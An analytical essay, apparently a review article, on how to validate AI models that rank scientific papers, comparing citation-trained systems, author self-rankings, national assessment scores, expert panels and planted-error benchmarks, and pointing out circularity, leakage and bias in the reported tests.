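An editor can't use the higher figure, because nobody knows at submission which papers will be among the most cited. Selecting test papers by their citations also changes the correlation, usually by lowering it. By the formula for restricted range, keeping the most cited 42% of the papers should have reduced the correlation from 0.612 to about 0.40, but it rose. The developers attribute the rise to noise among papers with few citations. If so, ReviewGuard orders well-cited papers well and the rest poorly. But an editor looking for overlooked work mainly needs to tell the two groups apart.

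Even the full set depends on what happened to the papers after rejection. The developers could match only 23% of the rejected papers in their data to later publications. This test can't show whether ReviewGuard gives high ratings to many papers that never appeared anywhere.

Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The correlation is 0.79 on a random fifth of the 2,365 papers, about six standard errors above the 0.612 for the whole set. Reviewers' ratings average 5.32 for the hundred most cited papers in the top thousand and 5.06 for the hundred least cited, with no steady trend in between. The reported correlation of 0.492 should produce a gap of about 0.8 points, even if the ratings had a standard deviation of only half a point. So ReviewGuard's true lead over reviewers could be larger or smaller than reported.

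Overlap with the training data affects other results. ReviewGuard's correlation with citations was 0.427 among the thousand most cited accepted papers, compared with 0.18 for reviewers. But its developers had trained it on those papers' citation counts, so this shows only how well it fitted them, as *ReviewGuard* acknowledges. The rejected papers were not in the training data, but they come from the same years as the accepted ones, and the developers counted citations for both in December 2025. The model could have learned from the accepted papers of 2024 which topics became popular that year, then applied this to rejected papers on the same topics. Its correlation was 0.651 for papers that first appeared after June 2024, but the same objection applies. A fair test would train the model only on citations available by a certain date, then compare its predictions with the citations that later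 papers go on to receive.

If the reported correlations with the outcome are right (0.776 for the model and 0.492 for reviewers), ReviewGuard must pass the added-information test. A model that predicts an outcome better than reviewers do always has a positive partial correlation with it after controlling for reviewers' scores, however much the model and reviewers agree. For ReviewGuard, that partial correlation is at least 0.69.

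ReviewGuard did much less well on the most practical test. The developers had checked the citations of 91 other rejected papers, 20 of which had at least 29 citations. Three of the nine papers that ReviewGuard rated highest were among those 20, while picking nine at random would have found two on average. Among the 2,365 papers, 211 reached 29 citations. ReviewGuard rated only 20 of those 211 at 7 or more, although reviewers rated only three that highly.

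### Can citations still test a model trained on them?

Training on citations has an advantage over training on reviews, because the model can learn to give high rankings to papers that committees reject. Scientific Judge's citation training used no reviews, and the second stage of ReviewGuard's training gave no reward for matching reviewers. Citations also exist for millions of papers in fields where reviews are confidential.

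ReviewGuard's results suggest, however, that independence from reviewers matters less than it seems. The Expert model learned only from reviews, yet it achieved two-thirds of ReviewGuard's reported lead over the reviewers. Much of that gain could come from averaging out noise in the reviewers' ratings. If those ratings were as reliable as at ICLR 2025, a model that perfectly imitated the reviewers' shared opinion would have a correlation of about 0.60 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the ratings themselves.

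The disadvantage is that citations are no longer a useful check on a model trained to predict them. A good result shows that the training worked, just as agreement with reviewers does for a model trained on review scores. *ReviewGuard* concedes this "inherent circularity". It also warns that using predicted citations to decide which papers to keep would be a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

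The machines from the earlier example show how much citations and quality can differ. Reviewers' scores were H = 0.6 Q + 0.6 T + noise, where Q is quality and T is shared taste. Machine A detected only Q, and machine B detected only T. Suppose that citations are C = 0.4 Q + 0.6 T + noise, and add a machine P, trained until it predicts citations as well as Q and T allow. The last two columns give each machine's partial correlation with citations and with the independent measure K = 0.5 Q + noise, holding reviewers' scores fixed.

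| Source of the scores | Correlation with citations | Correlation with quality | Added information about citations | Added information about K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers (H) | 0.60 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Machine A | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Machine B | 0.48 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.17 |
| Machine P | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Machine P predicts citations much better than reviewers do and adds the most information about citations, but it assesses quality slightly less accurately than reviewers. Machine A assesses quality most accurately but almost fails the test on citations. With K as the outcome, the order is right. B's result is negative because, among papers with equal reviewer scores, the more fashionable ones tend to be worse.

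Passing the test therefore shows that a ranking contains information about the outcome that this panel's scores lack. The test can't show whether that information concerns quality, because that depends on the outcome. A developer can still use citations for training, but needs a different reference measure to show that the model judges quality.

Tong and colleagues also tested their trained model against review scores and Altmetric scores, the latter of which count attention in news, social media and similar places. The model picked the paper with more attention in 86.3% of 599 pairs. But a model that had learned only which topics are popular would also do well on these measures, so success on them doesn't show that the model learned anything else.

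They also defend this approach philosophically, citing David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges and treating citations as the scientific community's verdict. If quality means that verdict, training on citations is training on quality. However, people also cite papers for reasons that involve no verdict, such as having used a dataset. Researchers' verdicts can also differ sharply. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers to choose between proposed research directions and found opposite preferences about the same pairs. They argue that citations and reviews, once combined, teach a model the taste of a population rather than that of any particular researcher. A model trained this way could therefore miss something that one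 specialist would see.

### Is the extra signal topic popularity?

The best evidence that it may be is a simple statistical model that *ReviewGuard* uses for comparison. The model predicts citations from a paper's year, venue, topic and authors, and from a numerical summary of its title and abstract. It can't check a proof or an experiment, yet its correlation with citations was 0.53, slightly above the 0.492 reported for reviewers. By the same arithmetic as before, its partial correlation would be at least 0.23.

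ReviewGuard gains little from the body of a paper. Its correlation was 0.741 with only the title and abstract, and 0.776 when it also read the opening of the main text. It never reads more than about 2,000 tokens (word fragments), so it usually misses most of the experiments. Removing author names and affiliations lowered the correlation only to 0.768, so it doesn't rely much on those either. When its developers compared papers with others from the same broad field and year, the correlation was still 0.729, so differences between fields can't fully explain it, though popularity can also vary a great deal within a field.

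Tong and colleagues used tighter controls. They tested Scientific Judge on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year, and on 245 pairs with similar topics. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in both tests, so the model had learned more than which authors or broad topics attract citations. But similar papers can still differ in how many people will need them. In one example, the model correctly predicted that a paper on an optimisation method would be cited more than one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that interest in such methods would last longer. That forecast of use would have been just as sensible if the paper's experiments had been flawed.

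Group rating may draw on something similar. Huang and Zhou print one response, from an early run they later replaced, in which GPT-4o-mini scored five papers together. The response describes one paper's contribution as "somewhat niche" and notes that another might not appeal to a wide audience. It gives an 8 to a paper on making language models break their safety rules, citing the importance of AI security. Reviewers had given each of the five papers an average score of 1.4 or less. A single response can't explain the 0.304, but it shows how comparing papers on different topics can bring audience size into a model's assessment.

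Evidence from finance suggests otherwise. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, used GPT-4o to assess papers from 2024 finance meetings, then checked which ones appeared in the top three finance journals within two years. Journal reviews are confidential, so they controlled for the authors' institutions, publication records and editorial experience instead of reviewer scores. A paper whose overall score was one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in those journals. The model's training data ended before the meetings, and when they asked it whether each paper had been published, it gave a don't-know response for 90% of them.

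The predictive information came from the model's scores for correctness and clarity, not from its scores for originality and significance. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5 and in a small sample of accounting papers. Their conclusion that language models can check whether research is right but not whether it matters is too strong for these data. Only about 18 of the 276 finance papers reached the top three journals, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the significance score. Correct and clearly written papers may also need fewer revisions and so be more likely to appear within two years. Because the outcome is a decision by editors and referees, the study can show which of the model's judgments agree with theirs, but not that the model detected something they missed.

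## Can authors or fresh expert panels supply an independent judgement?

Reviewers' scores come from the process that a model ranking might replace, and citations partly depend on that process. A developer can avoid relying on either by asking people who had no part in the original decisions, such as the papers' authors or a new expert panel, to judge the papers. Their judgements may be independent of one review process, but they are still human and may share reviewers' preference for polished prose and fashionable topics.

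In the earlier example, machine A detects only quality, while the reviewers respond equally to quality and shared taste. If all the scores follow bell curves, A is right about 63% of the time when it and the reviewers put a pair of papers in different orders. But a fresh panel with the same tastes as the reviewers would side with the reviewers on 64% of those pairs. When A's order differs from that of machine B, which detects only taste, the panel would agree with each machine half the time.

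A fresh panel solves some problems because its random errors are independent of the reviewers' errors, its verdicts cannot have leaked into the model's training data, and it did not decide which papers got published. It can also reduce the influence of taste if its organisers hide the authors' names and ask narrow questions. If a panel's scores were 0.7 Q + noise, with no shared taste, it would side with A against the reviewers in 58% of disputes.

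### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know which of their experiments barely worked and which results surprised them. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to collect this knowledge at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Just after the submission deadline, they asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers by quality, and 1,342 researchers ranked 2,592 submissions.

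The authors ranked their papers before seeing ICML's reviews, so those reviews could not have influenced the rankings. Earlier reviews may have, because some authors were resubmitting papers that another conference had rejected, and they tended to rank these papers low.

Authors and reviewers agreed only slightly. The papers that authors ranked highest averaged 4.80 in review scores before the authors' replies, compared with 4.50 for those ranked lowest. For 42% of authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the highest-ranked one.

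*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* followed 1,527 of the submissions for 16 months. Authors' top-ranked papers averaged 20 citations, twice the average for their bottom-ranked ones. The next table compares each author's top and bottom papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the reviewers' final scores.

| How the papers were ordered | Accepted papers: average citations, top and bottom | Rejected papers: average citations, top and bottom |
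|---|---|---|
| Author's ranking | 27.4 and 13.8 | 12.4 and 6.4 |
| Reviewers' final scores | 25.6 and 17.6 | 10.0 and 9.2 |

The study concludes that authors' self-rankings predict citations better than review scores do. For accepted papers, that conclusion depends on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. The papers that authors ranked highest averaged 13.5 more citations than those they ranked lowest, and the same gap for reviewers' scores was 7.9. The comparison covers about 280 authors, so leaving this paper out would reduce the first gap to about 10 and increase the second to about 11. The medians for self-rankings are also much closer than the averages, at 8 citations for the highest-ranked papers and 6 for the lowest.

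The evidence is stronger among rejected papers, where authors' self-rankings separated well-cited papers from poorly cited ones, while the difference for reviewers' scores could easily be chance. However, splitting the papers by decision puts reviewers at a disadvantage, because their scores vary much less among papers that received the same decision. It is safer to conclude that authors know something reviewers' scores don't capture, since among papers with similar review scores, the ones authors ranked higher still received more citations.

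Comparing papers by the same author removes much of the effect of fame. It also roughly controls for topic, because most researchers work in one area at a time. But a top-ranked paper may still have a more famous coauthor. Authors may also put more effort into promoting and extending the work they like best, which would make their rankings partly self-fulfilling.

In the study, top-ranked papers were already collecting citations at twice the rate in the first two months after the conference opened, too soon for publicity there to have led to new papers citing them. The pattern also held without self-citations. But more than a quarter of the submissions were online before the deadline, so some authors may already have known how other researchers were receiving their papers.

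Neither study tested a model ranking, but the test would be simple. A developer would check how often the model placed the paper an author ranked highest above the one they ranked lowest. Reviewers did so for about 58% of authors. With 1,342 authors, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the test could detect a model that did about four points better than the reviewers. Because the model would only compare papers by the same person, it could not pass by favouring famous laboratories, but the test could not reveal such favouritism either. It also would not measure how well the model compares papers by different authors, which is most of what a conference needs.

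The 2023 papers are now old enough that current models' training data can include evidence of which ones became famous. The same research group ran similar surveys at ICML 2024, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. The NeurIPS survey is the latest and would be the best place to start.

### How the Isotonic Mechanism rewards honesty

Authors at ICML 2023 had little reason to lie, because the organisers had told them their rankings would not affect decisions. Only 59% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it did affect decisions.

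The Isotonic Mechanism, which the statistician Weijie Su proposed in 2021, uses authors' rankings while giving them a reason to be honest. It adjusts the reviewers' scores to fit the author's order, keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. Suppose four papers have average scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author says that the third is better than the second. The mechanism replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, so the new scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

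The total is still 22, so an author cannot raise the scores of all their papers at once. A false ranking usually makes the mechanism average scores that were already in the right order, which lowers a strong paper's score towards that of a weaker one. Whether this hurts the author depends on what the author wants.

Suppose an author expects scores of 8 and 5 for two papers. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, and a reversed ranking changes both to 6.5. If a paper's value to its author rises with the square of its score, the honest ranking gives a total value of 64 + 25 = 89, compared with 84.5 for the reversed one. The proof that honesty is the author's best strategy assumes that, as in this example, each extra point is worth more on a paper that already scores well. But if the conference accepts every paper above 6 and the author only wants acceptances, reversing the ranking gets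 both papers accepted instead of one.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, discuss this problem and several others that commentators raised. Authors may rank a paper higher because they are its first author, or to help a student who is about to graduate. They may submit low-effort papers just to lengthen their rankings. Because conferences recur every year, they can also learn which tricks work.

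Su and colleagues tested the mechanism on scores from ICML 2023. They took one reviewer's score for each paper, adjusted it using the authors' rankings, and compared it with the average of the other reviewers' scores. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by about 21% in a version that divides long rankings by topic. Because the comparison was again with reviewers' scores, this shows only that authors can help predict what reviewers think.

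ICML 2026 was the first conference to use the adjusted scores in its decisions, and the organisers planned to report the results later in the year. Authors' rankings become part of the review process once a conference uses them this way, so a developer who wants an independent measure needs rankings that authors gave when nothing depended on them.

### What a department's average hides

Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a much larger source of expert judgement. Universities submit their best work, and two experts in the field give each article one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. About £14 billion of funding depended on the 2021 results, so the assessors had reason to be careful. They assessed the articles anew, but they could see which journals had accepted them.

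*In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) used these results to test GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 107,212 articles. Each model scored every article five times from its title and abstract, and Thelwall averaged each model's scores. The REF had destroyed the scores for individual articles, so he gave every article the average score of its department's articles.

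GPT-4o's scores correlated with these averages at 0.42, and combining the two models raised the correlation to 0.44. GPT-4o's correlation was positive in 33 of 34 fields. Citation rates, adjusted for field and year, correlated at only 0.22.

A department's average cannot show whether the model identified the best articles within that department. Suppose a tenth of the variation in article quality lies between departments and the rest lies within them. A model that scored every article perfectly would have a correlation of √0.1, or 0.32, with the departmental averages, whereas a model that only identified each article's department, and gave every article from that department the same score, could reach 1.

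If a model could not recognise departments, dividing its correlation by the ceiling of 0.32 would fairly estimate how well it scored individual articles. Thelwall calculated such a ceiling for each field from article scores he had seen before their deletion. In one field, the correlation exceeded the ceiling. Thelwall suggests that good departments may specialise in topics that ChatGPT scores highly regardless of each article's quality.

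The comparison with citations has a related weakness, because the citations were adjusted for field, which removes any advantage from working on a popular subject, and ChatGPT's scores were not. This matters less within fields, where ChatGPT's lead was less consistent. It beat early citations in 26 of the 34 fields, and citations up to December 2024 in 21.

Leaked results are a smaller worry. To use the public departmental scores, the model would have had to work out an article's department from its abstract and then connect it to a spreadsheet of results, which Thelwall thinks unlikely. Thelwall discloses that OpenAI paid for most of the GPT-4o queries.

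Better evidence would come from scores for individual articles. Thelwall cites an earlier test on 51 papers by one author, using quality scores that had never been public. The average of 30 ChatGPT scores per paper correlated with those quality scores at 0.66. Differences in fame between authors can't explain that result, but the sample is small and comes from one person's work. The organisers of a national assessment could provide much stronger evidence by running a model on every article before they delete the scores, then publishing only the correlations.

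Even then, ChatGPT would have had only the abstracts. Thelwall writes that it is "only guessing" at quality from them, and that it did worse in earlier tests when it was given whole papers. A reader may be able to tell from an abstract whether a question is ambitious, but usually cannot check whether the analysis is right.

### Paid evaluators outside the journals

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes the results. It does not accept or reject papers, so its evaluators don't have to choose which ones should fill a limited number of places. They rate each paper on seven criteria, including overall quality, as a percentile. According to its *Unjournal data update*, a rating of 70 means the paper is better than 70% of the serious research in its area that the evaluator has read in the past three years. Evaluators also give a range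 they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, gave OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 Pro the same instructions for 60 papers, using a single prompt per paper and no literature search. On overall quality, the model's ranking agreed with individual expert evaluators at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. But the model bunched its ratings towards the middle of the scale and sometimes missed problems that the experts had raised.

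This benchmark avoids the unequal comparison in the Kurate study because it compares both the model and the human with one other person. If two evaluators correlate at r, each correlates with their shared opinion at √r. So a model that also correlates with individual evaluators at r predicts the shared opinion as well as another evaluator would. Klotzbücher and colleagues therefore describe GPT-5 Pro as comparable to an additional expert rater.

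The benchmark becomes easier to pass as evaluators agree less. If taste made up half of their shared opinion, a machine that detected only taste would pass whenever r was 0.5 or lower. With only 60 papers, the study could also miss a moderate difference between the model and the experts.

Low agreement is also common when experts assess research after publication. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) has its conclusion in its title.

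The Unjournal's main advantage is that it is still evaluating papers. A developer could record a model's ranking of papers before evaluators assess them, then compare it with their evaluations. The model could not have memorised these reviews, because they would not yet exist when it ranked the papers. Klotzbücher and colleagues propose using future evaluations in this way.

The Unjournal also asks its evaluators which tier of journal should publish a paper and which tier will. The first answer is a judgement of merit and the second is a forecast. An evaluator might think that a careful study with a dull result deserves a top journal but won't get into one. Researchers could compare human and model forecasts by checking both against where the paper is eventually published. But using journal placement to validate a replacement for peer review is circular, because editors and referees decide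 where a paper appears.

### QED Science and "The 1%"

In June 2026, the AI company QED Science (2026) released "The 1%", a list of the top 574 of 57,455 biology preprints from bioRxiv. Its system had scored the preprints for originality and validity, with the authors' names and institutions removed. The company describes its score as a validated measure of scientific quality, and an accompanying white paper presents three studies in support.

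Booeshaghi (2026), in *Does your paper really suck?*, examines all three. In the first, experts labelled 975 published papers as limited, satisfactory or strong. The QED score separated limited papers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.804 for journal rank, a citation-based rating of the journal that published the paper. The two were nearly equal at identifying strong papers, with AUROCs of 0.782 and 0.774. Booeshaghi objects that the company does not say who the experts were, or whether they knew which journal had published each paper. Without that information, nobody can tell how independent the labels were of journal rank.

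For the second study, the company scored 2,879 preprints and compared the scores with the rank of the journals that later published them. The correlation was 0.63 overall, ranging from 0.39 in systems biology to 0.78 in genetics. The company blamed the weaker results on noise in journal rank. A noisy measure can still help validate a model if its errors are unrelated to the model's, so Booeshaghi goes too far in replying that agreement with such a noisy measure can't validate anything. The main problem is that the journals and the model may share biases. Agreement with journal rank also can't support the company's claim that its score is better than journal rank.

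The third study was better suited to that claim. The company looked for pairs of preprints that the QED score and journal rank put in opposite orders, kept the 100 strongest disagreements, and asked 15 experts which paper in each pair was better. It reported results for the 70 pairs on which the experts were confident.

Only pairs that two rankings order differently can show which ranking agrees more with experts, because a verdict on any other pair counts equally for or against both. Suppose two rankings disagree about 30% of all pairs, and experts side with the first in 75% of those disputes and with the second in 25%. The first ranking then agrees with the experts 15 percentage points more often across all pairs (30% × (75% − 25%)). Asking experts about the other 70% of pairs would show how often both rankings are wrong, but it could not change the difference between them.

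The experts favoured the QED score, but reports of the result differ. Spichak (2026), in *Can AI Judge Study Quality?*, reports that they agreed with it in more than 64% of the 70 cases, while QED Science's announcement gives 75% of "decisive" cases. Both figures would be right if, for instance, the experts chose the paper with the higher QED score in 45 pairs, the one from the higher-ranked journal in 15, and neither in 10. In that case, the 30 omitted pairs could have erased the QED score's lead, since the two sides would have been level at 45 each if the experts had chosen the paper from the higher-ranked journal in all of them.

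The choice of pairs may also have helped the QED score. According to Booeshaghi, the company measured disagreement by subtracting the logarithm of journal rank from the QED score. QED scores go up to 100, while the logarithm stays in single figures even for the highest-ranked journals. Unless the company first put the two on a common scale, it would mainly have given the experts pairs with very different QED scores, for which the QED ranking was clearest. Some of those pairs might have come from journals of almost equal rank, which would make journal rank a poor guide to the better paper.

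The two papers in each pair also often differed in topic and style, so an expert might have preferred the one on the more familiar subject. Since 15 people judged all the pairs, a few strong preferences could have affected many verdicts.

In *My Peer Review of The 1%*, Blekhman objects more broadly that most scientists already consider journal rank a poor guide to the quality of a single paper, so a score that beats it proves little. He would compare the score with independent reviews by experts in each field. He also criticises the company for keeping its method secret and for choosing both the test papers and the panel. Oded Rechavi, a co-founder of QED Science, told Spichak that the code is proprietary. Outsiders could test the score without the code if the company let them choose the papers and the experts.

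QED Science also argues against journal rank by noting that 12.9% of the papers it scored highly ended up in lower-ranked journals. This is a failure of the journals only if QED's scores for those papers were right, which is the point in dispute.

### Does the skew in the list show bias?

Both critics found that "The 1%" favoured some places over others. Blekhman counted the authors' institutions and found Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology near the top, with 18 of the top 20 in the United States or Europe. Booeshaghi found only three preprints with an African affiliation in the top 1%, compared with 933 in the rest, and no African institution led any of the three. The top 1% also included 11 preprints with a South American affiliation. If it had included the same proportion of preprints from every region, there would have been about ten from Africa and about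 23 from South America.

Rechavi replied that prestigious institutions have more money and more established researchers, so they are more likely to do good research. This explanation is reasonable, but the counts alone can't refute either it or Blekhman's, which is that the system learned from experts at those institutions and now reproduces their preferences. Removing names from a manuscript would not prevent this, since expensive equipment, large samples and fluent English would still be visible.

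A panel could help decide between the two explanations. The experts would compare pairs of papers on similar questions, where the QED score ranked the paper from a wealthy institution above the one from a poorer institution. They would not know where either paper came from. If they disagreed with the score more often on these pairs than on other pairs with equally large differences in score, the score would probably be biased. If they disagreed equally often on both, Rechavi's explanation would gain support, unless the experts shared the bias.

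### Designing a panel for disputed papers

The panel should judge a random sample of all the pairs that the model and the reviewers order differently, because the 100 most extreme cases don't allow an estimate of the overall difference between the model and the reviewers. Both papers in a pair should come from the same narrow field, and no paper should appear in many pairs. If the true rate at which experts side with the model is 60%, a study needs about 200 independent disputes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. The QED study had about 60 decisive verdicts, which were enough to detect only a large advantage.

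People independent of the model's developer should choose both the papers and the experts. Otherwise, a developer who knows the model's strengths can choose a field where it does well, or experts who are likely to agree with its rankings. A scientific society or an organisation like The Unjournal could make these choices after the developer has submitted a final ranking.

The experts should not know the authors, the journal, or which paper the model preferred. This is harder with preprints, which an expert may already have read, so the organisers should ask and replace anyone who recognises a paper. Writing style can also reveal which paper the model preferred. King and Worthington, whose blind judges compared AI and human reviews, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the AI judge simply preferred that style. The organisers could similarly have both papers edited into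 plain prose, if someone checked that the science had not changed.

The organisers should pre-register the study by publishing their plan before collecting any verdicts. The plan should specify how they will draw the sample, what they will ask, what counts as a confident verdict, and how they will handle pairs on which the experts are undecided. Counting each undecided pair as half a vote for each side is a simple way to keep these pairs in the results. At least two experts should judge every pair separately, so that readers can see how much the verdicts depend on who gave them.

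Experts should also answer separate questions about rigour and importance, because a single overall verdict could hide that the panel sided with the model on rigour but with the peer reviewers on importance. Krummel (2026), in *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes*, describes a biology trial with 162 reviews in which reviewers scored the two separately and agreed more about rigour than about importance. A panel can therefore probably settle disputes about rigour with fewer experts.

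These precautions do not remove the experts' shared taste. The organisers can reduce its influence by asking experts about the reasons for a dispute instead of which paper is better. If the model ranked a paper low because an experiment lacked a control group, an expert can correctly judge whether the control group is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it, even if they dislike the topic. In disputes about whether a result is exciting, experts have nothing comparable to check, so a fresh panel mainly provides another sample of expert opinion.

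## Can known errors, replications and retractions serve as the reference measure?

Whether a proof is valid or a result is true does not depend on the opinions of reviewers or language models, so facts of this kind come close to an independent measure. But in practice, establishing them often relies on a language model, the paper's own authors or a journal editor, and any of these can make mistakes.

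### Planting errors in published papers

The easiest way to know where a paper's errors are is to insert them. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025. They had a language model, either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, list each paper's main claims, then rewrite passages so that a given claim no longer held. The flaw had to fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the paper alone. The model dropped errors it rated too easy. A fresh copy of the model then searched each altered paper, and the researchers discarded every error it found. About 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's survived, and the final set has 713 paper-error pairs.

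Each tested model received the altered paper and listed up to ten passages that might contain errors, starting with the most serious. An answer counted as correct if any passage closely matched the text affected by the planted error, or if a language model judged that it did. This automatic scoring agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors within its ten passages but only 9% with its first passage.

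These detection rates cover only the errors left after the filters removed those a strong model could find, so they don't measure detection of errors in general. All five models tested also found fewer of the errors written by GPT-5 than of those written by Gemini, so the results depend on which model wrote the errors.

Later models have done much better on other sets of errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a system that used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to read papers passage by passage found 71.6% of planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the same model found 71 of the 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Some of the improvement over *FLAWS* may come from the errors being easier to find.

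Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two small open-weight reviewing models found less than 3% of the errors in either field, although one had been trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. A model can apparently learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find errors, though these models may have been too small.

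### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Nobody knows how often each kind of error occurs in real papers, so nobody can make a set of planted errors representative. Litvak found his first set too easy and made it harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. Together, the systems he tested caught 93 errors and missed seven, all of them omissions. In one paper, he had removed the statements about pre-registration and having reported all measures, and no system flagged their absence.

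The share of errors a system finds can depend heavily on the mix of errors. If a system finds 80% of altered statements and 30% of omissions, it would find 75% of the errors in a test set with 10% omissions, but only 55% of natural errors if half of those are omissions.

Using language models to write the errors also makes the test less independent. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their generated errors may be ones that language models easily notice, so the test could overstate how well models find the errors that matter to experts. They checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid errors, but this check doesn't show that scientists make similar ones.

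### Errors that authors admitted

Authors who find a serious mistake in their arXiv preprint can withdraw the paper and explain why. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, collected 1,225 withdrawn papers whose authors had identified an error that a reader could find in the manuscript. They tested five models on 245 of these papers, about half of them in mathematics. For 48% of the papers, OpenAI's o3 (2025) named the error the authors had identified among at most five criticisms.

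Two language models, o3 itself and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether a criticism matched the author's explanation, and both had to agree. The score for o3 would have been 80% with Gemini as the only judge and 50% with o3 as the only judge. The errors occurred naturally and the authors' admissions are credible, but the score depends heavily on the judge.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 29 known errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them. The Paper Assistant Tool, which runs the same model on separate parts of a paper and uses more computation on the harder ones, found 26. One of the researchers checked every grade. But the tool's last step includes a Google search that could find a correction or retraction notice. Zhang and Abernethy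 did not give their models web access for this reason.

Google also offered the tool to authors before the 2026 submission deadlines of ICML and STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In a later survey, 35% of 733 respondents at ICML and 12% of 124 at STOC said the tool had found significant theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix. The respondents may not be typical, but they confirmed natural errors in their own work before any conference reviewer had seen it. If authors kept their faulty drafts, a developer could test whether a model ranks each corrected paper above its draft.

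### Errors in papers that passed peer review

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a GPT-5-based checker to look for mistakes in 2,500 published machine-learning papers. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers examined 316 flags themselves and confirmed 263. They also planted 90 errors in papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them.

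A label that applies to nearly every paper can't separate good papers from bad ones. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found the same problem with three open-weight models, which reported "clear errors" in most of the articles they were given from eight journals.

Counting only serious errors would help. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged 24% of the ICLR papers and 31% of the NeurIPS papers as having at least one mistake that might affect how readers interpret or use the results. But seriousness is partly a matter of opinion. The checker, the researchers or both classified 100 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, but they agreed on only 62 of those.

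*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) assesses criticisms instead of papers. Its dataset covers 989 ICLR papers and contains 23,215 criticisms, 62% from human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 judged whether each criticism rested on correct premises and whether it threatened one of the paper's main claims. It judged the premises incorrect in 45% of the criticisms, and 27% met both conditions. Three experts who rated the criticisms of seven papers agreed with GPT-5.4 about as much as they agreed with each other.

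They then trained a small model, PaperCritic, to produce criticisms that pass both tests and cover the valid ones already known. On average, 47% of its criticisms passed, compared with 29% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, though Opus 5 covered more of the known valid criticisms (74% against 51%). GPT-5.4 graded this comparison and had also labelled PaperCritic's training data, so the result is partly circular. PaperCritic kept its overall lead when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded it instead, but GPT-5.4 had still chosen the list of valid criticisms.

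The false alarms in these studies are hard to compare, because the researchers used different definitions and different judges.

| Study | Criticisms rejected | Grounds for rejection | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Under 10% for most systems | Not a real error | Language models, with computer checks of mathematics and numbers |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 17% | Not a real error | The researchers |
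| Zhang and Abernethy | 64% to 77% | Not accepted by both judges | Two language models |
| Ryu and colleagues | 53% for PaperCritic, 71% for Opus 5 | Wrong or not serious | GPT-5.4 |

### From finding errors to ranking papers

A model that finds errors when told to look for them may still overlook them when it ranks papers. Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which language models did poorly at finding flaws when asked to review a paper, but better when asked specifically for errors. Ranking prompts are usually more like a request for a review. This difference may be shrinking in some models. In the astrophysics test, detailed checking instructions hardly changed GPT-5.5's detection rate, though they raised Claude Opus 4.7's from 37% to 53%.

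Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, come closest to testing a ranking by soundness. They used language models to describe experiments from highly rated machine-learning papers, and then to write a second version of each description with one methodological flaw, such as tuning one method more than the method it is compared with. The second version typically changed 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder design, and an answer counted only if it was right whichever design came first.

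Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid, based on a sample checked by people with graduate training in machine learning, so even a perfect judge would score about 90%. The researchers had also removed pairs that were easy for several models, so the models would do better on an unfiltered set.

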